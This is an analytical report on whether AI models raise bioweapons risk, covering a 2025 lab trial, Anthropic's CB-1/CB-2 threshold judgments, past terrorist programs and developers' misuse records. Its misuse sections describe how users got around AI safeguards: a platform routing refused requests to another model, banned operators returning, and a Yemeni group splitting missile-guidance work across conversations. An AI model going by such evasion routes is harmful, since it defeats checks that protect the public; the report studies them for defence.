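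The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. In the AI group 4 out of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 out of 76 did (6.6%). This result counts against the idea that 2025 models could turn ordinary students into virologists in a summer. It also shows that some novices could finish the tasks without any AI.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. After seeing the data, the researchers chose a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

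### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI had no effect. If they would not be surprising, the test has failed to find an effect. As with any search that finds nothing, how reassuring this is depends on how likely the test was to find an effect if there was one.

This trial had a low chance of detecting an effect because so few people finished. The organisers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Given how many actually did, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds of finishing, and about a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

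The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Effects anywhere in that range are reasonably compatible with the data. If novices without AI succeed 6.6% of the time, the rate with AI could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%. The trial therefore can't show whether the model lowers a beginner's chances of success or more than doubles them.

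The result should still change an analyst's mind somewhat. Suppose an analyst initially thought AI was equally likely to double the odds of finishing or to have no effect. Four successes in one group and five in the other are about 0.42 times as probable if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, so the analyst's estimate of the chance of a doubling should fall from 50% to about 30%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.16 and a revised chance of about 14%. Very large effects from these models on this task now look unlikely, but moderate effects are still plausible.

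People who want to show that AI is dangerous can misuse the trial too. The cell-growing result is statistically significant only if one excludes participants who missed too many sessions, and otherwise falls just short. A study with many tasks, milestones and subgroups will usually contain some number that seems to support their case by chance. The step-by-step results are more persuasive because nearly all of them point the same way, although the steps within a task depend on one another, so they aren't 21 separate findings.

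### Volunteers are not attackers

A proxy task may be easier or harder than the real task. The work in the 2025 trial was easier than an attacker's would be, because the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, treated the stages as separate tasks, and did not require anyone to work in secret.

Other features of the test made the task harder. Volunteers could work only in four-hour sessions and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. A committed attacker could practise for years, but motivation would probably improve results without AI too. Nobody knows whether determined people gain more from AI than students paid by the hour, or gain less because they would have succeeded without it.

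Averages can also hide the few people who gain enough from AI to do harm. If AI did nothing for 95 novices out of 100 but made the other five competent, a trial might find no significant effect, even though five more people could now do harm. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more from AI and found none, but they could check only the cell-growing task. People who used the models more did no better at that task.

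The choice of comparison group can change the answer as much as the choice of task can:

| Study | Models tested | Compared with | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Internet | 2024 |
| RAND | Models available in summer 2023 | Internet | 2024 |
| Los Alamos pilot | ChatGPT o1 | Internet, with experts helping when people got stuck | December 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Best models of mid-2025 | Internet with AI blocked | February 2026 |
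| Gupta and colleagues | One unreleased model | A search engine | July 2026 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 27 models | Web searches run by the testers | July 2026 |
| GAO | Four chatbots in spring 2026 | No comparison given | November 2026 |

Comparing people who use AI with people who use the internet without it can show what AI in general has added. A developer deciding whether a new model would make things worse needs to compare people using that model with people using the best model already available to anyone, since attackers who can't use the new model will use another. No study in the table made this comparison. Such a study would probably need to be larger than any so far, because the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and none.

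Participants' opinions about whether AI helped them are no substitute for a comparison group. Seven of the nine participants in Anthropic's crop exercise said the exercise would have been impossible without the model. Over the weeks of the 2025 laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

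### Results about models that no longer matter

A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse. The results that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 were for models from the summer of 2025, which were more than a year old by December 2026. RAND's finding is about models from 2023.

American agencies had the same difficulty with Iraq after UN inspectors left in 1998. Their 2002 estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile still relied on old accounts and didn't allow for the age of the data. They should have given a wider range of estimates, extended in both directions.

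The direction of change is better known for AI, because models have clearly become more capable since 2025. The models in the trial often gave volunteers wrong answers on one of the central tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. They advise against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do. An analyst should therefore extend the range mostly upwards, but it is unclear how far. The 2025 models already did very well on biology benchmarks, and this did not carry over to laboratory work, so higher scores may not carry over either. Nobody has published a trial of comparable size using 2026 models.

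### From test results to a threshold finding

Developers can't wait for such a trial before each release, so they combine the results of quicker tests to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

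As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, though it admits that it is hard to be sure they have. Several developers took similar precautions in 2025. The judgment is now most difficult for CB-2. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

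Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic described it as modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and again found CB-2 not crossed, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and hard-to-spot mistakes. Its summary did not repeat the earlier warning that the judgment was unclear. Biologists who had tested both models rated the newer one no higher, which may justify the omission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes, so "not crossed" may not mean the same thing for every model. Still, the omission should be explained, because the caveats about Iraq also disappeared from one assessment to the next.

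Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but they objected to how much the finding depended on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have judged the model, and only three of them rated its help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which compared the model with 57 human specialists, had given the humans two to ten times the model's resources. That would make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers but reported no independent assessment of the biological and chemical ones.

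The November 2026 finding on Claude Mythos 5.2 rests on similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which reports that teams with 16 hours and the model produced work that graders thought would have taken 15 working days without it. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found frequent failures of judgment, such as mistaking a minor variation on existing work for something new.

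The time saved nearly doubled, if graders' estimates from different exercises are comparable, which supports a pessimistic reading, but feasibility stayed low, which supports an optimistic one. The feasibility score is more relevant because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a leading specialist, not whether it saves time. The low score supports Anthropic's conclusion that CB-2 was not crossed, though the support would be stronger if Anthropic had stated beforehand what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Anthropic that CB-2 was not crossed but makes the same complaint, and says that in practice Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes".

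He also doubts that the method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. Each assessment compares a model with the previous one, and each has found a modest improvement, so many modest improvements could add up to a large one without any single assessment standing out. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, tied to whether a model has removed a particular bottleneck. Developers could test for that more directly than they could test whether a model matches a world-leading expert. Amazon's study shows that a developer can set its criteria before seeing the results, but it also shows the drawback of doing so, which is that a model can help in ways the criteria don't cover.

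## Do past failures predict what attackers with AI can do?

Many people who work against terrorism trust history more than tests of AI models. Police and security specialists often point out that Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed even though the group had money, premises, trained scientists and a leader willing to kill on a huge scale. They doubt that any other terrorist group could succeed where Aum failed. Marshall and Juelich, two researchers who kept hearing this argument, responded to it in the magazine War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026. Ovchinsky (2026) summarises their article in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм*.

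The argument from Aum uses past failures as a base rate for future ones. That is a sensible starting point, but the base rate applies only if future attackers face the obstacles that stopped earlier ones.

### What terrorists have managed so far

Peter Bergen's CTC Sentinel article on the fears that followed September 11 also describes what terrorists went on to do. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qa'ida in Iraq set off a series of bombs meant to spread chlorine. The CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers said that all the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine. The group's successor, Islamic State, used chlorine dozens of times. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard agent, but at much lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters at the time and could tax a population larger than New York City's.

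Ricin plotters achieved even less. Kamel Bourgass in Britain, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 and a doctor in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025 each worked on the poison or gathered material for it, but none used it. Bergen compares Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher whose anthrax letters killed five people, with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

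This record is less reassuring than it looks, because police or military action helped end several of the efforts. Police stopped the ricin plotters, American forces killed or captured many of the chlorine bombers, and an invasion ended al-Qa'ida's program in Afghanistan after about two years. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, stresses that American troops found laboratories where research was already under way. The group had little ability to cause mass casualties by then, but nobody knows what it would have achieved by 2005. Of the biological programs on the list, only Aum's ran for years with little interference and still failed.

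There are also very few cases. Suppose that Aum, al-Qa'ida and the three ricin plotters all count as failures. Even if each had a 25% chance of success, the chance that all five would fail was about 24%.

### Why Aum's biological program failed

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's biological work comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce the threat from biological weapons, his team interviewed key members of the cult at length, including some on death row. Former members may misremember events or play down their own part, but few terrorist groups have left such a detailed account of what went wrong.

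Marshall and Juelich use this research to argue that Aum had less expertise than people think. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological program, had studied veterinary medicine and started a graduate degree in virology but didn't finish it, though some accounts call him a virologist with a PhD. Either way, his subject was viruses, and Aum worked mostly on bacteria and their toxins. He also gave key tasks to members with no training in biology.

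The cult was also badly organised. Secrecy kept members with useful knowledge away from the problems they might have solved. People without technical understanding made technical decisions, and rivalry led members to use things they had not properly tested. The group considered buying a commercial sprayer, but delivery would have taken two months, so Asahara told his followers to build one, and it kept breaking down.

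According to Ovchinsky's summary, al-Qa'ida had similar trouble. It hoped that hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to start a biological program. The microbiologist it found, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he lacked staff, time and resources, and was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

Marshall and Juelich conclude that a better-organised group, or one that could get the right expertise from AI, might not repeat these failures. How much that weakens the base rate depends on whether Aum was unusually incompetent or typical of secret groups. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) that most covert programs start with little or no relevant expertise and then, to avoid detection, organise themselves in ways that make it hard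 to learn. If she is right, Aum was typical, its disorder came from working in secret, and the next group will probably have the same problem.

AI could solve some of these problems but not others. It might have filled the gaps in Endo's knowledge, but it would not have made Asahara willing to wait two months for a sprayer.

Bleek found that repeated failure did not discourage Aum. A group that makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of working, has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But Aum's attempts were not independent, because the same people kept making the same mistakes, and repeating an attempt without fixing a fatal flaw does not improve the odds. AI may therefore be most useful to a persistent group for diagnosing why its last attempt failed. Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, suggest that some of its factions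 already use AI to improve their ordinary operations after setbacks.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Since the 1980s, people have warned that some new technology would "de-skill" biological weapons, meaning that untrained people could make them. They said it about synthetic biology and gene editing, and now they say it about AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main argument, which is about weapons programs in general, is that these warnings mistake access to information for the ability to use it. Kathleen Vogel, another scholar in the field, has long made a similar argument.

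Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, then sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon from the instructions. They began to fill the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from Russia came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original.

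According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that how they do something matters. Some belongs to teams and is lost when the members separate, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A program also has to fit many stages together, and a group that does well at one stage can ruin the whole effort at the next. She adds that a beginner who gets advice from AI cannot tell when it is wrong. Anthropic's reviewers saw this with Mythos 5.1, when less knowledgeable users carried its errors forward.

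Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that trained people with good instructions can still fail. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because the Soviet Union wanted to produce a reliable military weapon in bulk, and an attacker might settle for much less. The staff also had written documents, which cannot answer questions. According to an article from the University of Cambridge, instructions from a chatbot are also unlikely to be enough for a usable weapon, but the article raises the question of what more interactive teaching might change.

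Scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological disasters, reject much of the argument. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and their co-authors accept that expert judgment takes years to acquire. But they think that people wrongly put it in the same category as basic laboratory skills:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
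|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure from start to finish | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

They argue that the simplest ways of doing harm need only basic skills, and note that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in a competition to engineer living things. But those students generally have teachers and proper laboratories, and they don't have to hide. In the large 2025 laboratory trial, about 6% of novices completed the central tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI. This suggests that combining basic skills into a finished piece of work is harder than learning them one at a time.

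Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind the whole process from choosing an agent to delivering it, while Jia and colleagues are writing about laboratory work, which a person could master and still have no weapon.

Both sides also have to explain why attacks remained rare while biology became easier. Teenagers now do experiments at home that once needed a professional laboratory, so some de-skilling has clearly taken place. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Hardly any of these graduates have tried to hurt anyone. Lack of skill therefore can't be the only reason attacks are rare, and AI that supplied only skill wouldn't make more people want to attack.

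### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

An analyst who wants to know how often such efforts succeed has to decide which past efforts to count.

| Comparison | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals trying to make ricin | Three plots | None used it, and police intervened each time |
| Terrorist groups trying biological weapons | Aum, al-Qa'ida | Neither produced an effective weapon |
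| Terrorist groups using chemical weapons | Aum, al-Qa'ida in Iraq, Islamic State | All three carried out attacks, but only Aum had a potent nerve agent |
| A specialist with access to a laboratory | Ivins | Killed five people |
| States | Soviet Union, Iraq | Both produced biological weapons |

The success rate ranges from zero to 100% across the rows, but no row has more than three cases, and the last may leave out states whose programs failed quietly. Still, the table shows where people disagree about AI. Those who expect little change think an extremist with a chatbot still belongs in the first two rows, while those who expect a great deal think AI will make him more like Ivins.

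Whether a predicted attack happened can depend on what counts as an attack. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. The chlorine bombs began the next year, and they count unless an attack has to kill thousands of people to qualify.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes this survey and tries to avoid depending on a single comparison. He works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to manage advanced AI, and he considers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Since that has never happened, he estimates the steps separately, using case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other fields. His model combines six quantities:

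1. The number of people with each level of training.
2. The share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory.
3. The share who could also get through the practical planning without anyone stopping them.
4. The share of those people who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.
6. The number of people an epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates the risk without a major advance in AI, then supposes two tests show that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and that it helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The estimated number of people able to carry out such an attack then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The death figures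 are averages over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody would die.

The risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers have less training, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. He also assumes that AI would double the share of less-trained people who try. Critics could reasonably challenge that assumption, since it means AI changes how many people make an attempt as well as how many could succeed.

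His figure for biologists is about 0.3 attempts a year for every million capable people. A rough check against history gives a similar rate. He counts about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, so one attack by such a person in 25 years is 0.27 per million a year. But this rate depends entirely on Ivins's attack. It falls to zero if the count starts in 2002, just after Ivins's letters, and to 0.13 if the count covers 50 years with the same number of biologists and no other attack.

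Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the estimates and supplied their own:

| | Righetti (90% range) | Typical reviewer (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, current AI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Yearly chance if AI passes both tests | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, current AI | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
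| Expected deaths a year if AI passes both tests | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The middle estimates are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers could see Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The published ranges also use the middle reviewer's answer at each point, so they show how unsure a typical reviewer was but not how much the reviewers disagreed.

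Righetti's range for the current risk reaches 1.4% a year, which is higher than his middle estimate of the risk with much better AI, so he is less sure how dangerous the world already is than how much danger AI would add. The ratio between the two estimates is probably more reliable than either one, because a mistake about how often attacks cause epidemics would change both in the same proportion.

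None of these figures shows that AI has passed either test. The 2025 laboratory trial found no gain on its central tasks, although its results could not quite rule out a gain of ten percentage points.

### Whether AI changes the picture

Bergen thinks that earlier fears of terrorists with such weapons were exaggerated but that AI may now make them realistic. He notes that in August 2026 scientists at Stanford announced 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. In a 2022 experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery model to search for toxic chemicals instead of safe ones, and it listed thousands within hours. He adds that terrorists are often well educated. Of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, more than half had attended university, and over half of those had studied science or technology.

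This evidence shows that some things are now possible, but it is a weak guide to terrorists' chances. Experts made the Stanford viruses, which were harmless to people, and listing a chemical does not show that anyone can produce it. The 79 jihadists carried out attacks well known for their scale, so they were probably more capable than most. The one-third figure from the Tech Against Terrorism pilot covered requests about terrorism in general, but Bergen retells it as if a third of the results gave real help with weapons of mass destruction.

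In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) object to prioritizing possibilities like these over current events. They complain that imagined AI bioweapons fill the headlines while Russia uses a choking agent, chloropicrin, in Ukraine and American agencies lose the staff who understand such weapons. They say speculation by people from other fields drowned out the specialists in the same way after September 11. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) goes further and argues that alarm about technology in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from jihadist terrorism.

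These are good reasons not to focus only on AI, but they don't show that the danger is small. Few people following current trends in early 1994 would have expected a religious cult to release a nerve agent, as Aum did in Matsumoto that June. Bergen quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on the tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and think something is likely because it is easy to describe.

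We can use a likelihood ratio to test Bergen's trust in warnings from industry leaders. A warning would be strong evidence if it could only hurt the person giving it. These warnings can hurt industry leaders by inviting regulation, but they also advertise how powerful the products are and may lead to rules that burden smaller competitors. Some leaders also founded their companies because they were already worried. If such leaders had a 90% chance of giving warnings when the danger is large and a 60% chance when it is small, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. An analyst who initially saw a 20% chance that the danger is large should then raise that estimate to about 27%.

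Industry leaders also know far more about models than about terrorists. Bergen cites a June 2026 warning by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI that some AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about laboratory procedures. Anyone can check this claim against published benchmarks, so it is credible regardless of who makes it. But industry leaders are not experts on whether a system that answers such questions can help someone make a weapon. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* finds that the people who understand the risks best mostly work in laboratories and government and do not write about them publicly. Advocacy groups write about the risks instead, and they have reasons to concentrate on the worst case.

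### Which barriers would have to fall

For the old record to stop being a guide, AI would have to remove whatever stopped the people in it.

Of the things past groups lacked, AI has come closest to supplying expertise. Aum's Endo had studied the wrong subject, and today's models can answer specialist questions across biology. They are less reliable at explaining why an experiment has failed, but they may already be better at it than anyone Aum had. There is much weaker evidence that AI can supply hands-on skill, and nobody has tested whether it can help a group through every stage in turn, which is the integration problem that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

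AI does little to help with impatient leaders or missing equipment. A person working alone would not have to obey a leader like Asahara or deal with rivals, but would also have no colleagues to help. Righetti treats avoiding the police as a separate barrier, which AI might lower by improving an attacker's planning. This barrier may be the most important for people like the ricin plotters, because in each case the police stopped them before they could attack.

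Attackers may also have little reason to choose biological weapons. Bergen notes that guns and vehicles are easier to use and have often killed more people. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI mainly to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. In Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, former members of Boko Haram say they began using AI years ago. Bergen reports that they used it to plan attacks and design explosives, and that none of this work involved weapons of mass destruction. If AI also makes bombs easier to build, most terrorists may have even less reason to try biological weapons.

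The past failure rate is therefore still a fair guide to impulsive amateurs and to groups run like Aum. It is a poor guide to a small group of patient, competent people who specifically want a biological weapon and lack only one kind of expertise, because the known record contains no such group.

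## What can AI developers learn from their own users' records?

AI developers hold records of what real customers asked a model and how it answered. These records add to the evidence from trials of AI models, which rely on volunteers, and from the best-documented terrorist weapons efforts, which took place before capable chatbots existed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, uses such records to describe activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the report concerns hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda, but it also describes five cases in biology. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products for biological weapons work.

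### Five biological cases

The users in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not report that any of them asked for a weapon. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries. It judged each case by the subject of the research, the institution behind it and how the user had reached Claude.

| Research | Reasons for concern | Signs of ordinary science | Help from Claude |
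|---|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military institute, through a platform that hid its users' location | Apparently civilian researchers studying a virus that causes natural outbreaks | None with the blocked grant application, but later some editing of research write-ups |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Hidden location and identity, and results that could help someone create a pandemic strain | A credible institution, and results that could help detect dangerous natural strains | Mostly clerical, from Anthropic's weakest models |
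| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | An anonymous account and a state-linked laboratory | A plan to show that removing a gene weakens the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | Hidden location, state support and links to export-controlled toxins | A stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants | Building a catalogue of toxins and a tool for designing variants |
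| Redesigned toxins | A state research program and deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly therapeutic aims | Computer design work and writing the reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse.

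Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude then helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The write-ups emphasised functions the virus had lost rather than gained. The scientists may have been disguising their work or simply describing their results.

Anthropic gave its clearest estimate of uplift in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters limited the work to two old or small models. Anthropic judged that these models helped mainly with routine data analysis and study design, and that its better models would have helped much more. Newer models did more in other cases. Opus 5 wrote the whole orthopoxvirus application, including its central hypothesis and statistical plan.

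None of this measures uplift. A trained virologist can write a grant application without help, so the hour with Opus 5 probably saved days or weeks of work without removing an obstacle. The records are good evidence of access and use, two of the links between an intention and a weapon, but weaker evidence of intent and of whether Claude got anyone past a step they were stuck on.

### How suspicious were the warning signs?

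Hiding one's location is the weakest of the signs. Anyone in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever their purpose. For the same reason, Iraq's use of middlemen to buy aluminium tubes did not show what the tubes were for. Anthropic's report describes many people who evaded its controls for commercial reasons. The Chinese AI company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its customers' requests to Claude, and a studio that made deceptive dating apps bought access through resellers.

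Sometimes someone other than the scientist did the concealing. The anonymous account in the orthopoxvirus case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the randomly generated email address is evidence about the reseller rather than the scientist. The chikungunya platform's developers wanted to give academic customers a service that didn't keep refusing their requests.

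Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, about the cases. He said that the pathogens were current public health threats and that studying them was "not suspicious on its own." A military institute's involvement doesn't show that research is offensive either, since the US military sponsors work on infectious diseases that could harm its troops. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can indicate a weapons program, but scientists may also just want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

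The researcher told Claude to keep the progress reports' descriptions of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein imprecise. This is harder to explain by a wish to use Claude, because a scientist who only wanted access would have no need for vague reports. The vagueness could be a sign of secret weapons work, or it could be a way to protect unpublished results or follow security rules about dangerous material. Anthropic did not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

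To judge whether the research belonged to a weapons program, Koblentz would want to know what each scientist had published, who funded the work, and whether the country had an active program. An intelligence agency might know some of this, but a conversation with Claude usually won't contain it.

Anthropic also warned that sophisticated users can make dangerous research look beneficial, and that the researchers themselves may not know its purpose, as many at Biopreparat did not. The comparison is a fair warning against treating sincere-looking research as proof of innocence. But an honest laboratory would produce the same conversations, so if Anthropic treated them as suspicious, it would be repeating the CIA's mistake over Iraq's mobile laboratories.

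### The month-long sweep

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical use looks like. Its review of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" is a better guide. The review found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential.

Given this result, a scientist should attract less suspicion merely for working at such an institution. The finding would be more useful if Anthropic had published how many of the 35 efforts worried it and why. The same review of American and European institutions would also help. If about the same share of work there had dual-use potential, the sweep would show only that biologists everywhere study dangerous things. A much higher share at the adversarial institutions would be a reason to look more closely, though they might just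 specialise in infectious disease.

### A rocket test in Yemen

The same report describes a weapons case in which the purpose was clear. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and worked on two longer-range missile programs. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work between conversations so that no single conversation revealed it.

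The group then fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic had no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon.

The Yemen records cover much more of the chain from intention to weapon than the biological records do. They contain evidence of intent and use, and an indirect report of a failed field test. Claude plausibly removed a real obstacle for the group, because it did work that would otherwise have required software engineers. But nobody knows how far the group would have got with human programmers or another model, and the failed test is poor evidence that the software worked.

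One reason for the difference is that missile guidance software is part of the weapon, so Claude's records contained some of the weapons work itself. In biology, much of the decisive work happens in a laboratory, where the AI developer cannot see it. Guidance software also has fewer innocent uses than a study of how a virus evades immunity. Developers should therefore not expect to recognise a biological weapons program as easily as Anthropic recognised this one.

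### Looking for ten people in a million

Developers can't read every conversation, so they use filters to pick out a few for review. Suppose a million people use a model, ten of them want to make a weapon, and a filter catches 90% of those ten while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag nine of the ten and about 1,000 innocent users. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users wants to make a weapon, even though the filter classifies 99.9% of people correctly.

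Changing the filter's settings involves a trade-off, as these illustrative figures show:

| Filter | Ill-intentioned users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are ill-intentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| First filter, then a review that keeps 90% of real threats and 1% of innocent users | 8 | 10 | 45% |

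The stricter filter in the second row finds about one more dangerous person but also flags 9,000 more innocent ones. The filter in the third row avoids flagging most innocent users but misses half of the people it is meant to find. A second review does much better than either, but only if it uses different evidence. A reviewer who rereads the same alarming words will tend to repeat the filter's mistakes. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's investigators added new evidence by looking at the institution and at how the request had reached Claude.

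OpenAI hopes to find new evidence in how people behave over time. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the company concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of work with a model, which would give the company time to notice a pattern. This should help to tell a would-be attacker from someone who asks one morbid question. It is less useful for telling an attacker from a scientist, because a scientist may also work on a dangerous virus for months, and the bird flu researcher's thousands of messages would fit either.

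Narrowing the search to specialists doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all ten ill-intentioned users are among 10,000 people who ask about advanced virology. The filter has far fewer people to examine, but their normal work looks much more like weapons work. If it wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate users, it still produces about 1,000 false flags.

Tighter filters also block innocent users. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a polemical essay, argues that if every new model had the safeguards that Claude Fable 5 had at release, people would lose help with health questions and undergraduate coursework. Companies have commercial reasons to listen to such complaints. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI's executives told staff its models should not refuse too often, because refusals might block health researchers.

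By design, Anthropic's filter let through most of the work on venoms and toxins. It is meant to keep novices from learning to make known weapons capable of catastrophe, while these scientists were studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't identify intent in such research. It therefore wants to offer its most capable biology models only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

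### What other companies have disclosed

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's records on biological weapons comes from current and former employees. On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate and deadly. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

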